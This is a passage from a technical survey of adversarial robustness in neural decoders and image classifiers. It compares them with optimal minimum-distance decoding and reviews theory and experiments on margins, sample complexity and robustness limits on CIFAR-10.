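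An attacker who does not know the message is much less effective. A fixed perturbation aimed at three positions where two codewords differ pushes only two of the 16 codewords straight towards a neighbour. The average block error rate is then about 4%, compared with about 5% for Gaussian noise of the same power in the seven coordinates. Other fixed perturbations may do somewhat better, but this result is consistent with the observation that fixed perturbations and Gaussian noise harm the Hamming link about equally. Guruswami and Smith similarly distinguish channels whose errors can depend on the transmitted word from those whose errors cannot.

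Random-noise performance does limit the damage from a fixed perturbation. If any decoder has error rate p under Gaussian noise, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that adding a fixed vector of length ℓ can raise its error rate to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ℓ/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For p = 0.084% and ℓ = 1.33, this limit is 38%. An autoencoder can therefore match the Hamming link under noise and still be far more vulnerable than 4%. No comparable limit exists for an attacker who adapts the perturbation to each received signal, as the example with the small balls shows.

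*A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (2021) also describes larger losses for autoencoders than for conventional links, and proposes a more robust design. In *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026) replace the gradient method with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of perturbations and combines the most damaging ones. They report that it generally causes more errors than earlier attacks, so the earlier results probably understated the vulnerability.

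### Longer codes and newer decoders

For low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, in which each parity check involves only a few bits, engineers usually use belief propagation instead of an exact search. Belief propagation repeatedly passes probability estimates between the bits and the parity checks. It is a strong practical reference but not the optimal decoder.

Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, compared two transformer decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT, with two versions of belief propagation, called min-sum and sum-product. For a code with 60 message bits and 121 transmitted bits, at their lowest noise level, the share of codewords decoded wrongly was:

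| Decoder | No attack | Random perturbation | Fixed perturbation | Perturbation fitted to each signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 17 |
| CrossMPT | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 880 | 1 in 55 |
| Min-sum | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Sum-product | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Lei and colleagues designed both kinds of attack against ECCT and then applied them to the other decoders, so the table shows the worst case for ECCT only. An attack designed against belief propagation might damage its performance much more than these did.

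The stated size of the perturbations is also doubtful. Lei and colleagues limit their length to 0.001 times that of the received signal, or about 0.012 for this code, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.50 in each coordinate. By the bound above, a fixed perturbation this short could raise ECCT's error rate only to about 1 in 10,000, so the reported 1 in 800 is impossible at that length. They also describe the limit as a thousandth of the signal's energy, which would allow a length of about 0.39 and an error rate of up to 1 in 670. Even at that length, a random perturbation should have hardly any effect, but theirs tripled ECCT's error rate. The experiment suggests that the transformer decoders are more sensitive than belief propagation, but it cannot establish how small their margins are.

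A weak attack can cause the opposite problem by making a fragile receiver look robust. Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, tested two neural receivers for 5G signals, each followed by ten rounds of belief propagation. Standard attacks, which trace the gradient of the final error back through the whole chain, did little more damage than Gaussian noise at low and moderate power.

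The receivers were not robust, however. Each round of belief propagation shrank the gradient by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, which left almost no gradient for the attack to use. When Saini and colleagues instead attacked the receiver's estimates of the bits before they reached belief propagation, the block error rate rose by up to four orders of magnitude. One receiver lost about half its blocks when the perturbation was 10 decibels weaker than the signal, even under channel conditions that were not used to craft the attack. Gaussian noise needed about seven times as much power to cause the same loss.

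Saini and colleagues add the perturbation directly at the antennas, whereas a real jammer's signal would first travel through the air. They also don't run the attack on a classical receiver, so their result shows that the neural receivers are fragile but not that a better receiver would be less fragile.

Short codes allow a more decisive test because the minimum-distance decoder's margin has an exact value. Saini and colleagues cite Shen and Li (2025), who use interval analysis to verify neural decoders for BCH codes, another family of error-correcting codes. Interval analysis bounds a network's outputs over a range of inputs, so combining it with an attack could bound the robustness ratio from both sides.

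## Can training find the optimal rule, and can a network compute it?

A trained network can fall short of the optimal decoder for several reasons. Training may settle on a fragile rule even though the network could represent a robust one. There may be too few training examples to determine the robust rule, or the rule may take too much computation. Each obstacle has been easiest to study in models without the others.

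### Clusters that share a label

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, study a case in which a network can compute the optimal rule but training does not find it. The data come from k equally likely Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, split between two labels. Each cluster has a centre μⱼ of length √d and isotropic noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1. The centres are nearly orthogonal, so any two are about √(2d) apart.

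A two-layer ReLU network with one hidden unit per cluster can classify these data robustly. Unit j computes

ReLU(4μⱼ·x/d − 2),

and the network adds the outputs of the units for positive clusters and subtracts the others. At the centre μⱼ, unit j outputs 2, while every other unit receives about −2 and outputs 0. Frei and colleagues prove that, for large enough d, changing the network's answer at a typical input takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. This bound is cautious. With exactly orthogonal centres, the output at a centre reaches zero only after a perturbation of length √d/2, compared with a margin of √(d/2) for the minimum-distance decoder.

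Training leads elsewhere. Frei and colleagues analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. They use a known theorem about where it ends up. Once the average loss on n training points falls below 1/n, the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of this problem:

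minimise the total squared weight, subject to a score of at least 1 for the right label at every training point.

Every network satisfying these conditions is provably accurate on new inputs but fragile. If each label has at least a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length order √(d/k) changes the answer on almost every input. The attacker needs only one direction, the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones, and reverses its sign according to the label. The same direction works against every network that gradient flow can reach, whatever its width or starting weights.

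The theorem requires at least k ln²d training examples, and fewer than a bound that grows faster than any power of d. It also limits the number of clusters, their overlap and the noise. With orthogonal centres, d = 3,072 and σ = 1/√d, these limits allow up to nine clusters. At σ = 1, even two clusters would require about 1.4 million dimensions. The theorem therefore applies to very high dimensions, and only experiments can show whether its conclusion holds in ordinary dimensions.

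The earlier *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proved a similar result for nearly orthogonal training points. That assumption requires fewer points than coordinates, and the result covers only perturbations of the training points.

A lack of data cannot explain the fragility here, because the same training examples are enough for a robust rule if the learner stores them. Frei and colleagues point out that the nearest-neighbour rule, which is a minimum-distance decoder with the training examples as codewords, has a margin of order √d when σ = 1/√d.

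### How averaging shrinks the margin

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) show in *Feature Averaging* that training points every hidden unit that counts towards the positive label in nearly the same direction, the average of all the positive centres. It points the units for the negative label towards the average of the negative centres.

The effect is easy to calculate when the cluster centres are orthogonal. Suppose the centre of cluster j is √d in coordinate j and zero elsewhere, and half of the k clusters are positive and half negative. The averaging network compares the sum of the positive clusters' coordinates with the sum of the negative clusters' coordinates. At a positive centre, the first sum is √d and the second is 0. An attacker can make the sums equal by lowering each coordinate in the first sum by √d/k and raising each coordinate in the second by the same amount, which is a perturbation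 of length √(d/k).

The minimum-distance decoder compares the largest positive coordinate with the largest negative one. Small changes to many coordinates don't help the attacker, who has to lower one coordinate from √d to √d/2 and raise another from 0 to √d/2. The margin is √(d/2) for any number of clusters. The robustness ratio of the averaging network is therefore √(2/k). With d = 3,072:

| Number of clusters | Averaging network's margin | Decoder's margin | Robustness ratio |
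|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 39.2 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 7.8 | 39.2 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 3.9 | 39.2 | 0.10 |
| 3,072 | 1.0 | 39.2 | 0.03 |

With two clusters, each average is a single centre, so averaging loses nothing. The ratio approaches the factor of 1/√d from Gao and colleagues only when there are about as many clusters as coordinates.

The averaging network also compresses features. Its decision depends almost entirely on one direction, and only a fraction √(2/k) of the difference between two opposite centres lies along that direction. Xie and colleagues had to assume the compression was random, but Li and colleagues prove that, for these data, training itself produces a poor direction.

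Ordinary errors provide little signal for training. At σ = 1 and k = 50, the boundary is 7.8 standard deviations from each centre, so random noise almost never moves an input across it.

### Why training prefers the average

A rough explanation is that training starts with tiny weights, so the network's outputs are close to zero and every training point has about the same influence on the weights. A unit that counts towards the positive label moves towards the positive points on which it is active and away from the negative ones. In the model of Li and colleagues, the noise vectors are about as long as the cluster centres, so a random unit is active on some points of every cluster and moves towards all the positive centres. As the scores grow, the logistic loss gives clusters with low scores more influence, which evens out the clusters' contributions to the weights.

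Li and colleagues' theorem covers a finite number of training steps, which matters because training can take extremely long to get close to the limit that Frei and colleagues study. The distance to that limit may shrink only like 1/log t after t steps, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps.

In exchange, Li and colleagues need stricter assumptions. The centres are exactly orthogonal, σ is 1, and training changes only the first layer. The number of hidden units is proportional to k, and the step size and starting weights are very small. The number of examples must be at least of order k⁷, and d at least of order k¹⁰. If the unstated constant were 1, ten clusters would need ten billion coordinates. Li and colleagues say they chose these powers to simplify the calculations. In their experiment with k = 10, d = 3,072 and 1,000 examples, the units still learned averages,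 so the effect does not depend on the extreme dimensions in the proof.

A second explanation is the size of the weights. In the orthogonal example with k = 10 and d = 3,072, suppose each kind of network must give a score of exactly 1 at every centre.

The averaging network then has a total squared weight of about 0.16. A network with one thresholded unit per cluster, like the robust one above, has a total of about 20, mostly because the thresholds count as weights. Minimising the total therefore strongly favours the averaging network.

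Small weights guarantee some robustness because they limit how fast the output can change. This guarantee depends on the total weight across all units, but only the units active near an input affect how the output changes there. The robust network usually has just one such unit, so its large total weight makes the guaranteed margin much smaller than the actual one.

### Changing the activation or the labels

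Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, change the hidden units so that they tend to align with individual centres during training. Their polynomial ReLU raises the ordinary ReLU output to a power p and divides it by the length of the unit's weight vector to the power p − 1. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary output by the cosine of the angle between input and weights, raised to the power p − 1. A unit pointing towards an average of centres is at a wide angle to every centre, so its output shrinks.

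Their K centres are orthogonal and have length 1, and the noise has variance α²/D in each of D coordinates. For D/α² much larger than K² log K, they prove that the averaging classifier fails against perturbations slightly longer than 1/√K. A classifier with one polynomial unit per centre and p ≥ 2 withstands almost any perturbation shorter than √2/2. Centres of opposite classes are √2 apart, so no classifier can guarantee a radius larger than √2/2 at both. The minimum-distance decoder's margin is also √2/2.

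The activation's power matters even when each unit already points to its own centre. Suppose there are ten clusters, five with each label, and an attacker starts at a positive centre and raises the five negative coordinates by t each. This adds 5t to the negative score with ordinary ReLU units without thresholds, but only 5t² with squared units. Spreading a perturbation thinly over many clusters therefore works against ordinary units but is nearly useless against squared ones. The margins are 0.41 for the ordinary units and 0.71 for the squared ones, compared with 0.32 for averaging.

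These results concern classifiers that Min and Vidal constructed. In 2024 they conjectured, but did not prove, that gradient flow from small starting weights finds the averaging classifier when p = 1 and the robust classifier when p is from 3 up to some limit. If p is too large, almost every unit's output is close to zero and training stalls. Li and colleagues later proved the conjecture for p = 1 in their own setting, with the second layer fixed.

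In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) determine the largest Euclidean attack that any accurate classifier can withstand when the data have two labels and come from isotropic Gaussian clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1. They then prove that, without using any adversarial examples, gradient flow on a two-layer network with polynomial ReLU units finds a classifier that reaches this limit. Standard training can therefore find an optimally robust rule if the architecture suits the data, though here the data were simple enough for the researchers to know which architecture to use.

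More detailed labels can have the same effect. Li and colleagues keep ordinary ReLU units but label each training example with its cluster, one of k. Their network has a few units per cluster and no thresholds, and they train it with cross-entropy loss. To predict one of the two original labels, they add up the probabilities of the clusters with each label. Under the same data assumptions but after more training steps, each unit points towards one cluster centre and the network tolerates perturbations of order √d.

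Li and colleagues construct another network that names the cluster correctly on nearly every input but is still fragile, so the extra labels do not guarantee robustness. Each unit points towards its own centre plus the sum of all centres with the same label, which leaves a margin of roughly 2√(d/k) when k is large. Gradient descent avoids this solution because each unit has to distinguish its cluster from the others, so pointing towards their centres no longer helps.

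They also tested finer labels on real images. For CIFAR-10, they merged the first five classes into one label and the last five into another, and for MNIST they used odd and even digits. On both, ResNet18 networks trained on all ten classes resisted attacks better at the two-label task than networks trained on two labels. These results support the prediction about labels, but averaging may not be the only reason for the difference, because a network that learns ten classes may also learn other useful features. They measured the margins with gradient attacks, and nobody knows the optimal margin for these images.

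### When the training objective is the problem

With averaging, training fails to find a more robust rule that is just as accurate. Standard training can also find the Bayes-optimal rule and still produce a fragile classifier, because that rule can itself be fragile.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) analyses a network that learns each new task from labelled examples in its input, without changing its weights. Each task has two equally likely Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. All tasks use the same μ and Σ, but each applies its own random rotation to the data. The attacker changes only the input to be classified, by a Euclidean distance of less than ‖μ‖.

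The network is a linear transformer, a simplified transformer with no softmax in its attention layers. Kumano proves that if the network has at least r layers and training minimises the loss on worst-case perturbed inputs, its robust error exceeds the lowest possible value by at most order 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of training tasks and N is the number of labelled examples. Here r is the number of distinct noise variances among the principal directions of Σ in which μ has a component. In an experiment with r = 10, two layers were already nearly optimal.

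This theorem assumes that training finds the best weights within a fixed size limit. Kumano proves that gradient flow reaches the optimum only for two-layer networks with r ≤ 2 when training is restricted to one weight matrix.

Standard training leaves a gap when r is at least 2, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The theorem thus reflects the difference between the Bayes-optimal and adversarial Bayes classifiers discussed earlier. When r is 1, as with isotropic noise, the gap disappears because the two classifiers coincide.

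Kumano's experiment with 100 coordinates, r = 10 and an attack radius of 0.8 gives an idea of the size of the gap. The optimal accuracies below follow from the formulas for Gaussian classes, and the others are for ten-layer networks with 1,000 training tasks and 1,000 examples per task:

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 99.3% | 5% |
| Standard training | 98.4% | 45.1% |
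| Adversarial training | 94.0% | 77.6% |
| Highest possible under attack | – | 77.8% |

The network from standard training was far more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier, because it had not quite learned that classifier's heavy reliance on the least noisy directions. Using the Bayes-optimal rule as the benchmark would hide the fact that the network fell more than 30 percentage points short of what was possible under attack.

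### How many examples a robust rule needs

Even a perfect training method has to estimate the classes from examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, show that this can be much harder when the rule must be robust. They use two equally likely Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with centres θ and −θ of length about √d and isotropic noise whose standard deviation σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

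A single labelled example is then enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. The learner multiplies the example by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. If an attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, where ε is at most 1/4, averaging these products over about ε²√d examples gives weights with a robust error of at most 1%. When θ is random and σ is at the top of the range, every learning method has an expected robust error close to one half if it has fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a factor of log d.

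Errors in the learned weights do more harm under attack than under random noise. Each weight learned from one example is a coordinate of θ, about 1 in size, plus noise of size σ. On a new input, the effects of these errors have random signs and largely cancel. But an attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of the weight, so the effects add up. Their total is roughly εdσ, while the classifier relies on a difference of about d. Averaging n examples divides the errors by √n, so n has to be about ε²σ², or ε²√d when σ is proportional to d^(1/4).

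An example with d = 3,072, θ = (1, …, 1) and σ = 4.8 gives these approximate values:

| Examples | Ordinary error | Robust error for changes up to 0.25 | Euclidean margin at a centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 11 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003% | 30 |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁵ | below 10⁻¹⁴ | 50 |
| Unlimited | below 10⁻³⁰ | below 10⁻¹⁷ | 55 |

A learner with one example has a robustness ratio of only 0.20, although its architecture is right and its training has no harmful bias. Comparing it with a decoder that knows the true centres doesn't separate the effect of missing information from that of poor learning. The nearest-centre rule with centres estimated from the same examples is a fairer benchmark.

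Prior knowledge of the data can reduce the number of examples training needs. Schmidt and colleagues also consider inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, where each coordinate matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so a rule that rounds first needs only one example, while linear rules without rounding need many more. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step during training greatly reduced the number of examples needed.

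In 2018, a network trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images classified all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be too small for a standard convolutional network to learn robust classification.

Dan and colleagues give sharper rates for two Gaussian classes with any common covariance and many kinds of attack, including Euclidean and maximum-coordinate ones. Suppose the attacker moves the centres as close together as possible, and let r be the Mahalanobis distance that remains. The amount by which the robust error exceeds its minimum is then about

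e^(−r²/8) × d/n,

up to factors that matter less. No method can guarantee a better rate over all pairs of classes with the same r. Their own method achieves it by estimating the mean and covariance, calculating the attacker's best shift from these estimates, and building the optimal weights for the shifted centres. It needs only a modest amount of computation.

As data increases, the weights learned by Schmidt and colleagues' method approach θ, which gives the nearest-centre rule. That rule may not be the best against maximum-coordinate attacks, so the method does not always converge to the optimum. In a simulation with 50 coordinates, Dan and colleagues found that the excess error of Schmidt's method stopped falling, while that of their own method continued towards zero.

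The excess error falls in proportion to d/n with or without an attacker, but an attacker increases the factor multiplying d/n. With isotropic noise of σ = 1, centres at a distance of 2 from the midpoint and an attack radius of 1, r falls from 4 to 2, and the excess error for the same number of examples is about e^1.5, or 4.5, times as large. With centres at a distance of 6 and an attack radius of 3, it is about 700,000 times as large, although both excess errors may be tiny.

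More training data doesn't always close the gap between a trained network and the optimal rule. The convolutional networks of Richardson and Weiss stayed fragile even with a million training images, and the linear networks of Gao and colleagues fell short even after training on every possible input.

### The cost of finding the nearest codeword

A minimum-distance decoder with k centres needs k dot products. For ten centres and 3,072 coordinates, that is about 31,000 multiplications, far fewer than most image classifiers use, so computation is not an obstacle for the cluster models above.

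The codebook x = Az of Gao and colleagues is different because it has 2ᵈ codewords. At d = 17 there are 131,072, which a computer can check almost instantly. At d = 64, checking them all would take almost 600 years at a billion codewords a second.

Faster methods exist for particular codes, but probably not for all of them. Berlekamp, McEliece and van Tilborg proved in 1978 that finding the nearest codeword in Hamming distance is NP-hard for general binary linear codes. The result concerns the worst case for methods that must work on any code, but a network learns one code, and its weights might store the results of a long calculation done in advance.

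Sphere decoding reduces the search by fixing the entries of z one at a time. With the earlier columns (5, 0) and (3, 1) and a received point of (7, 0.6), the second coordinate depends only on z₂, so the search starts there. For z₂ = +1, the squared error in that coordinate is 0.16, and the best choice of z₁ adds 1, for a total of 1.16. For z₂ = −1, the squared error in the second coordinate is 2.56, which exceeds 1.16, so the decoder can reject both remaining codewords without computing the error in the first coordinate.

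If the received point is (3.5, 0.1), the search cannot stop so early. In the second coordinate, z₂ = +1 gives a slightly smaller error than z₂ = −1 (0.81 against 1.21). But the smallest total error is 21.1 with z₂ = +1 and 3.5 with z₂ = −1, so the nearest codeword has z₂ = −1. A linear network with exact outputs uses only the second coordinate and gets this label wrong.

Noise and attacks make such cases more common, so a sphere decoder has to do more computation on disturbed inputs, while an ordinary feedforward network does the same amount for every input. At the codewords, multiplying by A⁻¹ recovers z exactly and with little computation, so in this model the computationally demanding part of decoding is tolerating perturbations.

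### When no efficient classifier is robust

Computer scientists have constructed tasks for which no efficient method can reach the optimum. In the basic construction, the input encodes the label twice. One coordinate is 0.1 for the positive label and −0.1 for the negative one. The other coordinates, each +1 or −1, also determine the label, but only through a function that takes impractically long to compute.

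An efficient classifier can read the small coordinate and make no errors. But an attacker can erase that coordinate with a perturbation of length 0.1, and the remaining coordinates are almost useless to an efficient classifier. A classifier with unlimited time can ignore the small coordinate, round the others and compute the function. Its margin is at least 1, because an attacker has to push at least one of the other coordinates from 1 or −1 to zero to change its output.

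Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) prove that such tasks exist. In related constructions, an efficient robust classifier exists but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can find it from examples. Dan and colleagues cite two 2018 papers by Bubeck and colleagues among the work showing that learning a robust model can be computationally hard.

A robustness ratio of 0.1 on a task like this would be the best any practical classifier could do. But the designers chose the hard functions deliberately, and there is little reason to expect such functions in photographs. People quickly recognise objects under perturbations that fool networks, which suggests that fairly robust and efficient rules exist for images.

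Exact search is infeasible for long codes, so the best known efficient decoder is a more useful reference. This is why engineers compare neural decoders with belief propagation. The codes in existing experiments are short enough to decode exactly. At d = 17, exact decoding takes little computation, so computational difficulty does not explain why the ReLU networks of Gao and colleagues performed so much worse than the exact decoder.

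## What can stand in for the optimal decoder when the distribution is unknown?

For natural photographs, Gao and colleagues used half the distance between pairs of images in place of the unknown optimal margin, but no known classifier has that margin. Other researchers have tried four substitutes: the nearest stored image, lower bounds on the error of any classifier, human judgement, and Gaussian models of a network's features. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy these substitutes give ranges from below 70% to 100%.

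Robust accuracy is 100% minus the robust error. The usual test on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, a maximum-coordinate perturbation of 8/255, or about 0.031.

### The nearest stored image

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart differently labelled images are in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For every training and test image in four datasets, they found the closest training image with a different label, using maximum-coordinate distance. The datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine classes.

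| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test to a training image | Half the training distance ÷ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

These figures leave out a few bad images, such as three photographs that appear twice in Restricted ImageNet, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog. In all four datasets, the smallest distance between differently labelled images is more than twice the attack radius, so an attacker cannot move two such images to the same point.

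Yang and colleagues prove that a robust rule then exists. Their rule outputs the class nearest to the input, where a class is the set of all inputs that can occur with a given label. This is a minimum-distance decoder in which every input that can occur is a codeword. If the classes are at least 2r apart, every unperturbed input has a margin of at least r under any distance measure, by the triangle-inequality argument used earlier for codewords.

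If we treat the measured images as the whole of each class, this rule labels all of them correctly under attack. But to recognise a new photograph of a ship, the rule needs a stored image of a ship that is nearer than every stored image of another class. The measurements show only that test images are at least 0.22 from images of other classes. A new ship could meet this condition and still be labelled "aeroplane", for example if the nearest stored ship is 0.6 away and the nearest stored aeroplane is 0.5 away. Yang and colleagues note that their rule differs from nearest-neighbour classification on any finite sample.

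Separation does not show that a task is learnable. If every CIFAR-10 image is given a random label, the same rule is still robust on all the stored images as long as no two nearly coincide, but no classifier can do better than guessing on new images. When Yang and colleagues tried random labels, the distances between classes shrank, so the real labels follow the geometry to some extent.

Noise can also inflate the maximum-coordinate distance. If two pictures of the same scene at CIFAR-10's resolution each have independent noise of σ = 0.02 in every colour value, the largest of their 3,072 differences is typically about 0.10, more than twice the attack radius. A rule can therefore tell two stored images apart by the noise in one pixel, but that noise doesn't help it classify a third picture.

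Standard networks can represent a robust rule for the stored images. When Yang and colleagues included the test images in training, the networks' robust accuracy on those images was at least 99.9% on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Without the test images, adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images, gave a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of about 93% on the training images but only 44% on the test images. The best combination they tried reached 52% by adding dropout, which switches off random units during training. They conclude that accuracy and robustness do not conflict in principle and that existing training methods generalise too poorly. That conclusion is well supported for these images, but extending it to all photographs requires assuming that the stored images fully represent their classes.

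### Images that an attacker can make identical

The smallest distance in a dataset depends on a single pair of images. Bhagoji and colleagues instead count how many pairs an attacker could confuse at each radius. They took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in each dataset. In the usual numbering, these are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and trainers in Fashion MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10.

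The minimum robust error comes from solving the matching problem described earlier, which forms as many pairs as possible of differently labelled images that are at most 2ε apart in Euclidean distance. For example, 400 pairs among the 4,000 images would mean a robust error of at least 10%, and some classifier achieves exactly this minimum. The pairs must not share images because a classifier can sometimes avoid many errors by misclassifying a single image. If one odd-looking 3 is close to fifty 7s, labelling it as a 7 causes one error but lets the classifier keep all fifty 7s correct despite that conflict.

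Bhagoji and colleagues compared this minimum with the robust error of adversarially trained networks on the same training images. The gap widened as the radius grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging above a Euclidean radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The limit was lowest on CIFAR-10 even though its cats and horses are farther apart than the classes in the other two datasets, as shown by the much larger radius an attacker needs to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing. Unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the gap, since the networks were tested on their training images, and a stronger attack could only widen it.

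The calculation gives almost no information about maximum-coordinate attacks of the usual size. If all differently labelled images are more than 2ε apart, as in the table above, there are no pairs and the minimum is zero.

The minimum robust error calculated on a sample is, on average, too low an estimate of the minimum for the full distribution, and in high dimensions it can be far too low. This is because the best classifier for the distribution has, on average, the same robust error on a random sample as on the distribution, and a classifier chosen to fit the sample does at least as well on that sample. A minimum of zero on a sample therefore does not mean that a robust classifier exists for the distribution.

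Gaussian data show how large the error can be. In one example, two equally likely classes have 784 coordinates, σ = 1 and centres 4 apart. With 2,000 points drawn from each class, points from opposite classes are typically about 40 apart, and even the closest of the four million pairs is about 35 apart. The matching calculation therefore gives a minimum error of zero for every radius up to about 17, although no classifier can beat guessing at a radius of 2, half the distance between the centres. At that radius, the calculation gives a nonzero minimum only if two points from opposite classes lie within 4 of each other, and finding such a pair would take an astronomical number of samples.

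Images vary in far fewer directions than this noise, so the underestimate is probably smaller for them. Still, the example shows that a high minimum is good evidence that the task is hard, while a low one may only mean that the sample is sparse.

### Filling in the space between images

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, try to estimate the full distribution. They use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every stored image and adds the bumps for each class. They then blur the result by spreading each input's probability evenly over all its allowed perturbations, and find the Bayes-optimal boundary between the blurred classes. They count every input within the attack radius of that boundary as an unavoidable error, along with any input farther away that the Bayes-optimal rule misclassifies.

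For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, this gives an upper limit of 67.49% on certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a verifier can prove the classifier is right under every allowed perturbation. The best result cited is 62.84%, from 2023. If the limit is correct, further work on certified training could add at most 4.65 percentage points.

But one network appears to exceed the limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that has 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at a radius of 8/255. An attacker limited to 2/255 cannot do more damage, so the network should keep at least 74% accuracy there. Zhang and Sun derive their limit from the data alone, so it should hold for every classifier, including those too large for a verifier to check. Both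 results can be right only if AutoAttack missed successful perturbations for more than 6% of the test images.

The formula itself also seems to overstate the unavoidable robust error. For two Gaussian classes with centres at −2 and +2, σ = 1 and a radius of 1, it gives 19.5%, but the nearest-centre rule has a robust error of only 15.9%. This check is not in the paper. The discrepancy arises because the formula first blurs the classes with random perturbations and then lets the attacker perturb the blurred inputs again.

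The limit is also uncertain because it depends on the width of the bumps in the density estimate. With very narrow bumps, the classes hardly overlap and the limit approaches 100%, which agrees with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. The limit falls as the bumps widen and overlap more. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which is too few to tell which width is right.

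Zhang and Sun answer the argument from separation with CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, in which annotators disagree about more than a third of them. If a blurry photograph could show either a cat or a dog, no classifier can be sure of labelling it correctly, however far it is from other stored images. This is a fair objection to treating the classes as perfectly separate, but how much this ambiguity lowers accuracy depends on how strongly people disagree.

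### How ambiguous images limit robustness

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, measured this disagreement. Their score for an image is

1 − (share of people who choose the official label) + (largest share who choose any other label).

If 80% of people give an image its official label, cat, and 15% call it a dog, its score is 0.35. A score of 0 means that everyone agrees with the official label, and a score of 1 means that another label is equally popular. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1 and about 2% score above 0.7, so disagreement is slight for most images.

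Zhang and Evans use these scores to estimate a ceiling on robust accuracy. An attack in effect expands the region of errors by ε, so the ceiling depends on how few other inputs can lie within ε of an error. To find that minimum, they search for the most compact set of errors of a given size.

The attacker's success rate depends heavily on where the classifier's errors lie. For the Gaussian classes with centres at −2 and +2 and σ = 1, suppose that the true label is always that of the nearer centre, the classifier gets 2.3% of inputs wrong, and the attacker's radius is 1. The attacker succeeds on 12% of inputs if all the errors lie in the far tail of one class, and on 21% if they lie next to the boundary. Zhang and Evans prove that the most compact set lies in the tail, but inputs there are the easiest to classify, so no sensible classifier would get them wrong.

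They therefore consider only sets of errors with an average score of at least 0.17, because the errors of the most robust networks at the time averaged between 0.17 and 0.23. For classifiers with at least 8% ordinary errors, this restriction lowers the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The best network they considered reached 66%.

Neither number is an upper limit for every classifier. A classifier with fewer ordinary errors could exceed both, and the threshold of 0.17 comes from existing networks, so the lower ceiling partly reflects how those networks behave. The search for compact sets is also greedy. If it misses a more compact set, the true ceiling is higher than the estimate.

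Ambiguous images do not account for much of the networks' weakness either. When Zhang and Evans let one network abstain on the 2% of images with the highest scores, its robust accuracy on the rest rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

### What people see in attacked images

An attack can change an image so much that the original label no longer fits. On CIFAR-10, where images have only 32 × 32 pixels, a perturbation of 8/255 is sometimes enough. Bartoldson and colleagues show an attacked image of a horse that people no longer recognise as a horse. A network that classifies the image as people do is still marked wrong, because the test uses the original label.

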